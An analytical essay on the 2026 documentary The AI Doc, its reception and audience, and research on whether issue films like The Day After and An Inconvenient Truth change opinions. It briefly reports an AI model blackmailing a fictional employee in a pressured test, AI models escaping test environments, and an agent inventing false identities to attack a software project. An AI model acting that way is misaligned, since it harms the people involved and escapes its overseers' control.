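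A scene about blackmail also leaves out context. Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Ladish replies that it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put strong pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. Viewers needed to hear both that nobody had trained the model to blackmail people and that the researchers had built a situation that pushed it toward blackmail.

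### The call to act

Near the end, Roher offers a cheerful conclusion with happy babies, then abandons it for an appeal to viewers. According to thezvi, he urges them to call their representatives in Congress and press for an international treaty. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026) lists transparency, independent evaluation and legal liability among the remedies. An on-screen code links to a campaign website, and the Center for Humane Technology provides a guide for discussing the film.

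TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) calls the film's conclusion generic, a message that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best, while Weiss-Blatt sees an attempt to recruit activists. Both can be accurate, because an organisation can recruit people with a general message and tell them later which laws to support. Viewers who sign up this way will know little about what they have joined.

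Roher told Bui, in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, that he pays for products from companies that share his values and votes for politicians who are active on AI. The word "apocaloptimist" expresses his belief that AI brings both disaster and promise, and that people can still steer it. In October 2026 he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned, but he evidently hasn't given up.

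### How many people saw it

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026, which is a wide release for a documentary. According to The Numbers, a website that tracks box-office results, it took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in all, with an average run of two weeks. At $12 a ticket, the total would represent about 106,000 people, or one American in every 3,200. Each cinema would have sold an average of about 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend.

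Many more people have been able to watch it at home. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza" cu AI-ul* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that the film reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May and Netflix in Romania on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) said that "hundreds of millions" of people could now see it conveniently. That figure is the potential audience, and neither Netflix nor Peacock appears to have published viewing figures for the film. Netflix normally releases viewing hours for its catalogue twice a year, so it may publish a figure for the film in 2027.

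There is also no public survey of the film's viewers, so nobody has shown whether they came away with a better idea of how AI works, a worse opinion of its present course, or neither. Measuring this now would be difficult because the news changed while the film moved from cinemas to Netflix. Antena 3 notes that, by September, heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace and AI models had escaped from test environments. Someone who watched the film that month and grew more worried might have done so without seeing it.

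One newcomer did describe the experience in Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*. The writer had been avoiding the subject but clicked on the film because its picture on Netflix included the question "What is AI?", and she was riveted. She could then explain why a race between companies that distrust one another is dangerous, since it takes only one of them to put speed before safety, which is close to Harris's main argument. She is a professional writer who had chosen to watch the film and explain it, so a typical viewer may remember less.

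Home viewing may also work against one of the film's purposes. Harris wants people to watch it with friends, church groups or colleagues, and the producer Diane Becker says the best part is the conversation afterwards. Watching in a group fits Harris's theory of common knowledge, but someone watching alone doesn't find out what other people think.

### Critics and defenders

Most reviews were favourable. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86 percent of 57 reviews as positive, and Metacritic gave an average score of 65 out of 100. But even critics who liked the film often had the same reservations.

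Many thought Roher was too easy on the executives. TheWrap objects that he gives equal credence to both sides without dealing with the executives' huge financial stake in AI. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, blames too much access and too little thought. thezvi admits that Roher did not grill the chief executives but defends the decision, arguing that he lacked the technical knowledge for harder questions and that friendly ones kept them talking. That is a fair reason not to debate training methods with Altman, but Roher needed no technical knowledge to press him on what evidence would make OpenAI stop.

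Weiss-Blatt instead wants background on the alarmed interviewees. She points out that Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, has called for a 20-year pause in AI development, and that the Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messages among people worried about existential risk. Viewers would have been better off knowing the interests of both the executives and the campaigners, which a few captions could have explained.

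Her larger criticism is that the film creates false balance by treating fringe views as equal to expert ones. She contrasts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. This contrast is unfair to the alarmed side, because the film also includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for his work on neural networks and is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. More seriously, no one in the film seems to argue for the normal technology view. Roher's optimists mostly promise rapid transformation too, so a viewer could easily conclude that the only question is whether superintelligence will save people or kill them.

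Other critics say the film spreads hype even when it is frightening. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that the panel there agreed that predictions of doom and of utopia both make AI seem immensely powerful, which helps the companies attract investment, contracts and users. The philosopher Susan Brison asked about the growing wealth inequality that the AI race makes worse. David Kraemer, who chairs the college's cognitive science programme, said many people feel AI has fallen out of the sky and that nothing can be done about it, when in fact people are building it. Muldowney and Bender go further and dismiss much of what both camps predict as "imaginary tech".

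That dismissal has become harder to defend in a year when AI agents have attacked real computer systems and solved famous problems in mathematics. The panel's point about who gains from the hype is sounder, and Brison's question matters whichever side is right about superintelligence. Brian Tallerico (2026), who is friendlier to the film, raises the same question in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. He praises the film for starting a conversation but wishes Roher had asked who will be able to afford the promised digital tutors and doctors. He also thinks it spends too little time on harms that have already happened, such as software that makes fake nude pictures and chatbots that have told people how to kill themselves.

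Defenders mostly reply that the film is for beginners. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* finds its style cloying but calls it "the perfect entry point for laypeople of all ages". Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says the film adds little new but is aimed at people who occasionally use a chatbot without knowing why chatbots are controversial. Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review* likes the personal story, since Roher asks what an ordinary parent would ask, but concedes that he explains AI at length without going deep. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *AI is crucial for us to understand* (2026) complains that the storybook narration and constant animation treat adults like children, and that the film turns to geopolitics, economics and the power of billionaires only after a long, simplistic set-up.

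Surveys support the defenders on one point. If fewer than three in ten Americans can pick the best description of how a chatbot answers, a film for beginners has a large potential audience. But beginners are also least able to notice when an expert exaggerates. A beginners' film that explains little therefore needs a tougher interviewer than a film for specialists does, though Roher chose to be sympathetic.

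Opposing camps have praised the film, which is another point in its favour. thezvi reports that Verdon called it pretty balanced and that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff want an international halt to developing superintelligence, highly recommended it. Each side evidently felt that Roher had let it make its case. That is a virtue in a documentary, but it may also let viewers find support for whatever they already believe. Bui predicts that an AI sceptic will probably leave with much the same opinion.

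### Two films that leave out other things

*Ghost in the Machine*, by Valerie Veatch, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in the same week as *The AI Doc* and takes a very different approach. Veatch became interested in the subject when OpenAI invited her and other artists to test its video generator, Sora. The racist and sexist results and the company's lack of interest in them horrified her. She read about the technology's history and eventually interviewed about three dozen experts, including philosophers, historians and cultural critics.

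The film opens with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that began praising Hitler within a day. Veatch then traces AI back through the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name to the founders of modern statistics, several of whom promoted eugenics, the belief that society should control who has children to improve the population. She also covers the environmental damage AI causes and the badly treated workers it depends on. TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* (2026) calls the film "a radical, necessary Molotov cocktail" but finds it odd that a film urging people to reject AI uses AI-generated images.

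Veatch left out the heads of AI companies. She says that their views already fill the newspapers, and that films featuring them end up concluding that the companies should keep building. Her approach makes it easier to see AI as something particular people chose to make at other people's expense, a view Kraemer found missing from *The AI Doc*. Viewers might leave wanting stronger rules on labour, copyright and electricity use, none of which depends on a forecast about superintelligence.

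However, viewers cannot judge from history how dangerous today's systems are. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a eugenicist, and medical researchers still use his methods to test whether drugs work. Similarly, the ugly origins of some ideas about intelligence don't show what a language model can or cannot do. Muldowney and Bender reject the complaint that the film is outdated, arguing that historical context does not expire. They are right about the history, but a viewer who learned about AI only from this film would be poorly prepared for the news that an agent had invented false identities to attack a software project.

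Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026, centers on people who helped create AI and later changed their minds about it. Elizabeth Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, writes that the film opens with Geoffrey Hinton, the 78-year-old Nobel laureate, who says his main mission now is to warn people. Weitzman found the film enlightening, but the people who made and spread AI scared her more than the technology did.

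Experts who change their minds about AI risk are persuasive because admitting they were wrong means giving up some pride and perhaps some income. Their change of mind is weaker evidence when a director chose them because of it. Suppose ten of a hundred AI pioneers became alarmed. A film about those ten could be accurate in every scene and still mislead viewers about what the field believes. Viewers would also need to hear why the other ninety were not persuaded.

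### Which risks the news covers

News reports reach far more people than any of these films, and they rank the risks differently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used a language model to pick out articles that described effects of AI and to summarise the negative effects. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles, about 38 percent of the total.

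The researchers sorted these effects into six groups. Risks to society came first, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Roher begins with extinction and loss of control, but these came fifth in the news. Critics who think talk of doom crowds out everything else may be generalising from the films and podcasts they know best.

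A second study by the same team shows how much such rankings depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 31,252 articles from six countries and sorted the risks with a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scheme groups environmental harm with harm to jobs and equality, and this combined group ranked first. Depending on which of the two rankings they saw, readers could believe that journalists neglect the environment or that they care about it a great deal.

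The second study also found that risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less attention. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Readers who think the main problem is malicious users will probably want different laws from readers who think it is lost jobs, even if both groups are equally worried.

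In both studies, paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from collecting most of the articles they had found. They obtained only 17.5 percent in the six-country study, so newspapers with paywalls are probably underrepresented. The articles in both studies also end in October 2024, before AI agents began to cause serious incidents, and loss of control may well have moved up the list since then.

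### Who speaks in the news

Company executives feature prominently in the coverage. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) summarises a study of 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. Chief executives made up 43 percent of the top groups of commentators. Among the industry's leaders, Altman had 33 percent of the coverage and Musk 27 percent, while Amodei, who warns about AI's dangers more often than most, had 4 percent. These three shares compare executives only with each other, so they don't show how often journalists quoted critics.

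Carma rated about 57 percent of the coverage as positive, and 69 percent of stories about investment. Positive coverage was more common around product launches, conferences and large deals than at other times, which suggests that companies influence what journalists write about by timing their announcements. Carma sells media monitoring to companies and its summary gives few details of its method, so its percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

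A 2018 study by Oxford's Reuters Institute measured the industry's influence more directly, finding that nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. In a later commentary from the same institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, rated the media's reporting on AI about two out of ten. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that journalists often rely on people at technology companies as sources. One of its examples is an article in which technology executives imagine chatbots inspiring pupils as beloved teachers do.

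Journalists have some good reasons to quote AI companies' staff and executives. Only a company's staff can describe a model it has not released, and an executive's promises are news if billions of dollars depend on them. But if a reporter asks an executive, rather than a head teacher, how AI will change teaching, readers learn what the company hopes to sell instead of whether children learn from it.

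Carma found that in February 2025 the media began to treat AI companies less as innovators and more as the parties mainly responsible for AI's risks. The change followed government bans on the Chinese model DeepSeek and news of several cases of criminal misuse. But when articles discussed whether people could trust AI, they most often mentioned accuracy, while audiences cared most about safety and preventing misuse.

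Small reporting errors can also add to the confusion over terms. Bui's article about the two Sundance films defines "generative AI" as AI that will reach superintelligence and surpass human abilities, but the term means AI that produces text, pictures or other content, as chatbots do. A reader who accepted Bui's definition could think that superintelligence is already available, or that tools like ChatGPT don't exist yet.

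### Online video and podcasts

Podcasts and online videos can reach audiences that a cinema documentary cannot. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 22 percent of Americans surveyed had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan in a single week. Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin talked about AI on Rogan's show in December 2023. In July 2025, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours released a YouTube film about the *AI 2027* scenario. It drew several million views within months, while *The AI Doc* sold roughly 100,000 cinema tickets. Views and ticket sales are not equivalent, because a view may last less than a minute and one person can account for several.

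A long interview gives a guest time to explain an argument step by step, which a news report rarely does. But the host is usually not an expert, and nobody else is there to object. Documentary makers can follow one expert with another who disagrees, as Roher did. Podcast listeners hear the other side only if they look for another episode, and they may prefer one with a guest they already agree with.

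## What earlier issue films did to their audiences

There is no public survey of people who watched *The AI Doc*, but researchers have studied the audiences of earlier films about large dangers. The film they have studied most closely is *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Estimates of its American audience range from 80 to 100 million people, out of a population of about 234 million. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of the film's reception (Overpeck, 2012), 62 percent of the households watching television at the time were watching it.

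The Day After follows doctors, farmers and airmen around Kansas City before and after a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. None of them expresses a political position, but the film contradicted officials under President Ronald Reagan, who had been telling Americans that they could survive a nuclear war. One official had said they could do so by digging a hole and covering it with a door and some earth. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call Reagan a liar.

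Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. The freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, hoped it would attract recruits. Conservatives feared it would cause panic and weaken support for deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. There was no panic, and the telephone lines that volunteers had set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

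### What changed after *The Day After*

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

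Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity and controversy added to its impact. Other news may have contributed, since the first of a new generation of American missiles reached West Germany that week. Surveying the same people twice can show that they changed, but it can't separate the film's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

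*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film, some with national samples and some with a single classroom. People thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, then less again. One of the studies, by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman in the *Journal of Politics*, found that this effect was strongest among less educated viewers. People who had read about the issue in newspapers or discussed it with others also thought about it more. After the broadcast, people were considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chances of rebuilding the country.

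Studies repeatedly found no change in viewers' attitudes to arms control or defence spending, whether researchers asked them minutes, days or months later.

Fiske also reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's belief that they could influence war and peace, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found that this belief weakened. The disagreement matters because Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing they could help prevent it. If a film makes people think about a danger more but also feel helpless, the two effects could cancel out.

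In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Only a few hours separated the surveys, so other news had little time to affect the answers. Views of nuclear war and defence changed little, and the messages that the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups received gave no sign of a new mass movement. The only unexpected result was a rise in support for Reagan.

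The White House had prepared for the film. After a preview, an official named Kevin Hopkins wrote to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, that the film could significantly affect public opinion. Hopkins urged the administration to limit the damage or use the film to promote its own policies. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC and said that American policy was already based on the idea that nuclear war was unacceptable. Some respondents to the later telephone survey may have just heard him.

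### Why opinions on weapons stayed the same

Fiske offers several explanations. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so support had little room to grow. The film did not discuss policy. People's policy views also come mainly from their values and the groups they belong to, which one evening of television is unlikely to change.

Viewers could also agree that nuclear war would be horrible and still draw opposite conclusions. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families' reactions to the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought that people who understood the stakes would become politically active. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw the film as propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves.

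Making people think about a problem can still affect politics. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two experiments in which television news influenced which problems viewers considered important and led them to give those problems more weight when judging the president's performance. A film about nuclear war could therefore have raised Reagan's standing among people who already trusted him on defence, without changing anyone's views on nuclear weapons.

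Real events may have affected worry about nuclear war more than the film did. Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), compares polls that asked an identically worded question. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" rose from 51 percent in June 1983 to 59 percent in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It was 60 percent in early December, less than three weeks after the film. Powell also found that Americans ranked the economy above nuclear war as a national problem in every year from 1982 to 1994.

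Research on two other productions gave similar results. According to Fiske, the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* made its viewers more anxious but did not change their views on nuclear policy. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet occupation troops travel under the United Nations flag. Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) cites polling by William Adams, who had also worked on the 1983 telephone surveys. Before the series, 49 percent of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job. Afterwards, 50 percent of viewers did.

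### Whether the film changed Reagan's mind

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if it persuades one powerful viewer. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Craig (2023) argues in the article *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

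The diary only weakly supports this claim. Reagan reacted by writing that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy and notes that he continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe.

Reagan's entry for 18 November shows signs of a change. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. He and Shultz had also discussed forming a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. But Reagan did not connect any of this with the film, which he mentioned only as propaganda. He called a briefing that day on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack "most sobering". Earlier that month, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken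 a NATO exercise for the start of a real attack.

The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt after watching the film, but it can't show what he would have done without seeing it. Several alarming things happened within a few weeks, and there is no comparison case that would separate the film's effect from theirs.

Webb (2019), in an Arms Control Association article also titled *The Day After*, repeats a popular story that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram in 1987 saying the film had played a part in the treaty. Webb gives no source for the telegram, and Meyer has called it a myth.

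### *An Inconvenient Truth* and carbon offsets

*An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which former vice president Al Gore explains climate change, let researchers study behaviour as well as opinions. Most of the film covers the evidence for climate change and its consequences. Specific suggestions, such as driving less and using less hot water, appear only during the credits.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, conducted one study with cinema audiences and another with students. Across the two studies, watching the film increased people's knowledge of what causes global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce their emissions. A month later, though, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action. Viewers who have just seen a film also know which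 answers its makers would like, so they may exaggerate what they are ready to do.

For *An inconvenient truth?* (2011), Beattie, Sale and McGuire showed participants emotional and informative clips from Gore's film. The clips made them less happy and less calm, but also more motivated to do something about climate change and more confident that they could. Schofield and Pavelchak, by contrast, found passive, depressed reactions to *The Day After* in 1983. One possible reason for the difference is that Gore told viewers they could help, while *The Day After* ended with a dying doctor in the ruins of his home.

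*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) compared purchases of carbon offsets in areas within ten miles of cinemas that showed the film with purchases in areas farther away. A carbon offset is a payment that funds projects such as planting trees, to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Jacobsen used a list of the 1,389 postal areas where cinemas showed the film and records of 12,902 offsets that the nonprofit Carbonfund sold between March 2006 and March 2008.

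Comparing sales before and after the release would not have been enough, because offsets were becoming more popular everywhere. Comparing areas near and far from the cinemas would not have been enough either, because people near them already bought more. Jacobsen therefore compared how much sales changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. If *N* stands for sales near the cinemas and *F* for sales farther away, the basic calculation is:

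effect = (*N* during ÷ *N* before) ÷ (*F* during ÷ *F* before) − 1

If sales near the cinemas rose from 100 to 180 while sales farther away rose from 100 to 120, the effect would be 1.8 ÷ 1.2 − 1, or 50 percent. Jacobsen used data from many months and estimated an effect of 45 to 63 percent for June and July 2006, depending on the statistical model. Five months after the release, the effect had fallen to about zero. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, but there was no second rise in summer 2007, when buyers would have had to renew. Carbonfund did not remind them that the year was up.

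This design has two advantages over a survey of viewers. Jacobsen measured actual purchases rather than promises to act, which people may give to please a researcher. He also compared everyone in one set of places with everyone in another, whether or not they had seen the film. People who cared about the climate were more likely to buy a ticket, but they already lived there before the film opened, so their presence alone could not explain a sudden rise in purchases in June.

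The film opened in more liberal areas, where something else, such as local news coverage, might have raised sales in exactly those two months. The method also misses any influence that reached both groups equally. If Gore's television interviews persuaded people all over the country to buy offsets, the film's full effect was larger than Jacobsen's estimate.

The increase was also small in absolute terms. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets near the cinemas in those two months, and Jacobsen calculates that 182 of them, worth about $16,000, were due to the film. If every other seller had the same increase, the extra offsets would have cancelled out a year's emissions from about 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households.

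Public opinion moved at the same time. Jacobsen cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 to 50 percent between June and July 2006. The polls had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the rise was due to the film. An article in The Conversation marking the film's tenth anniversary describes a study by Robert Brulle that found a link between how often the media mentioned the film and how urgent the public considered climate change.

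### What people have reported about *The Social Dilemma*

Claims about *The Social Dilemma*, in which Harris appeared, rest on weaker evidence. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* says that the film has reached more than 100 million people in 190 countries and that state and local officials often cite it as a reason for new rules, such as bans on social media in schools. It also says 42 state attorneys general cited the film as a catalyst when they sued Meta in 2023 over features they believed harmed children.

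These claims about the film's reach and influence come from an organisation that helped make it. The Center does not offer a survey of viewers before and after they watched, or a comparison with people who did not watch. The lawsuit also had other causes. In 2021, a year after the film came out, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal documents about the company's effects on teenagers, and several states announced an investigation soon afterwards.

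Accounts of how viewers behaved are mostly anecdotal. Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia project, describes viewers who announced on Twitter that they would delete their social media accounts and then found it hard to give them up. Barnet and Bossio (2020), in *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, thought the film explained the problems well but fell short on solutions. They also quote Facebook, which evidently thought the film could damage its reputation, as replying that it "buries the substance in sensationalism".

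### Four routes to influence

A film about a danger can have an effect in at least four ways:

- It can change the people who watch it.
- It can start a public discussion that also reaches people who don't watch.
- It can persuade someone with the power to make decisions.
- It can give campaigners an opportunity to recruit and lobby.

Research on one route of influence can easily miss the others. For example, a survey that compares viewers with non-viewers will underestimate a film's influence if discussion of the film changed both groups. This seems to have happened with *The Day After*.

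Campaigners worked hard to use that film. Freeze groups obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and sent out kits with discussion questions. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes in the days around the broadcast. Fiske reports that viewers did contact such groups, but mainly for information. Overpeck concludes that the film did not inspire public action by itself, because people on both sides of an existing dispute used it for their own purposes. The freeze movement had already peaked, having drawn a huge crowd to New York in June 1982 and then lost a vote in the Senate.

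Surveys are also bad at detecting a large effect on a very small number of people. The founder of the website Skeptical Science, who wrote The Conversation's article, had not given climate change much thought before he saw *An Inconvenient Truth*. The film led to arguments with relatives, and he went on to start the website and become a researcher in climate communication. Suppose one viewer in 100,000 has an experience like this. A film with 100 million viewers would produce 1,000 new campaigners or researchers, but a survey of 2,000 viewers would probably not include any of them.

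### Who watches, and how long the effects last

People choose which films to watch, which researchers call self-selection. If 70 percent of a documentary's viewers worry about its subject and 40 percent of other people do, the film may not have changed anyone's mind, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to watch it. Jacobsen quotes a joke in *Time* magazine that people who were already convinced saw Gore's film and worried more, while everyone else went to *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Meyer chose television for *The Day After* because he did not want to reach only people who already agreed with him.

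Online reviewers also select themselves, first by choosing to watch a film and then by choosing to write about it. *Beyond the Lens* (2025), a study of Amazon reviews of science documentaries, found that reviewers most often expressed an attitude to the film itself. Five-star reviews are therefore poor evidence that a film changed what people think about its subject.

A film can still influence viewers who chose to see it. Jacobsen found no sign that *An Inconvenient Truth* had less effect in conservative areas, and his estimates pointed slightly toward a larger effect there. Viewers who disagree with a film at first may be hard to attract but have more room to change their minds.

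It is harder to keep a film's effects from fading. The extra attention to nuclear war lasted for weeks, and the extra offset sales lasted for about four months at most. *Primetime Satan* (2026), a working paper on the American panic of the 1980s over supposed satanic crimes against children, suggests that frightening television can have longer-lasting effects and even change how people vote. The effect of living near an alleged case had vanished by 1992, after acquittals in the best-known trial and an FBI report that debunked the claims. The effect of exposure through the television network NBC faded more slowly, perhaps because viewers far from any case had no local event to correct what they had seen. The danger was imaginary, so a film that changes votes has not necessarily informed voters.

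Repetition probably helps too. Jacobsen mentions research showing that the Republican share of the vote rose in places where cable companies added Fox News, which broadcasts every day. But a brief effect can be enough if someone acts in time, since a law that legislators pass during a few weeks of public alarm remains after the alarm ends.

### How AI compares with nuclear war and climate change

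One argument for expecting a different result with AI is that audiences in 1983 could already picture a nuclear war. They had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered a world war. Fiske found that Americans described nuclear war much the same way in 1982 as in 1954. Powell reports that in March 1982, 53 percent already said they would not want to survive a nuclear war. The film made these images more vivid but told most viewers little they did not know.

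A film about AI has more to teach than one about nuclear war, since most people don't even know how a chatbot produces an answer. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were the most likely to say they had learned a lot from *The Day After*, which suggests that people learn more from a film when they know less about its subject. But the lack of a disaster like Hiroshima also makes AI risk harder to convey. A director can show a burning city, but an AI system that hides its aims looks the same as one that doesn't.

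Experts also disagree more about AI. In 1983 they argued about how to prevent a nuclear war and whether people could survive one, but nobody doubted that the bombs worked. With AI, they disagree about whether the worst dangers exist. In this respect AI is closer to climate change in 2006, when fewer than half of Americans saw solid evidence that people were warming the planet, although most climate scientists already agreed that people were.

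Climate change and AI also both involve things that people use and like. A driver has a reason to play down climate change, and someone who relies on a chatbot at work has a reason to play down the risks of AI. The viewers who couldn't leave social media had the same difficulty. Supporters of a nuclear freeze didn't, because they didn't have to give up anything they used themselves. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the carbon offset, a small purchase that lets a worried viewer do something the same evening.

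This also makes the effects of a film about AI harder to measure. Jacobsen warns that if 2 percent of an area's residents see a film and each changes a habit by 10 percent, the area's average changes by 0.2 percent, too little to detect. About one American in 3,200 saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema, so the same 10 percent change among its viewers would have moved the national average by about 0.003 percent.

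Opinions about AI policy may be easier to change than opinions about nuclear weapons were, because the subject is newer and fewer people have taken a side. They could also change in ways the film-makers did not intend. Reagan's officials accepted the message that nuclear war would be terrible and presented it as a reason to support their policy. The head of an AI company could likewise use a frightening film to argue for keeping a careful company in the lead.

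## Experiments on explaining AI and its risks

Studies of film audiences cannot easily separate a film's effect from that of other news. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a message and comparing those people with others who don't. Since 2022, several teams have done this with messages about AI, usually short texts. The study closest to what Harris hopes for, however, took place at a live event and had no comparison group.

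### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

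*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared attendees' views before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before and after answers for 89 of them. Among those 89, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

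The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only move in jumps. It moved up by one range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

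| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no clear link to their estimates, but afterwards those who had known the least tended to give the highest estimates.

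### Why the Harvard result is hard to generalise

People who choose to attend a talk on why everyone will die are not typical, so the event can't show how a person with no interest in AI would have reacted. Before Soares spoke, half of the matched attendees put the risk at around 50 percent or more, while the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. About 93 percent of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The share of attendees who agreed rose to 96 percent after the talk and had little room to rise further.

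The shift is unlikely to be due to chance, because a split of 29 to 6 would have been very rare if people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates. But without a control group, the study can't show which part of the evening changed people's answers. Some may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker wanted them to, although the survey was anonymous, and others because they had thought about the question for longer. The comparison also leaves out 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey. If many of them were sceptics who left early, the 89 who remained may have been easier to persuade than the audience as a whole.

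It would have been useful to compare this audience with one that heard an equally good speaker who thinks the danger is small. If newcomers in the second audience had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the result would mostly show that newcomers are easy to persuade. If they had barely changed their estimates, Soares's arguments would look stronger.

Soares was also evaluating his own talk. This is no reason to doubt the figures, and the paper openly discusses most of these problems. But an independent researcher might have added questions that could have embarrassed the speaker, such as whether people could describe the best argument against him. The survey didn't test knowledge, so it can't show whether those who became more worried understood more.

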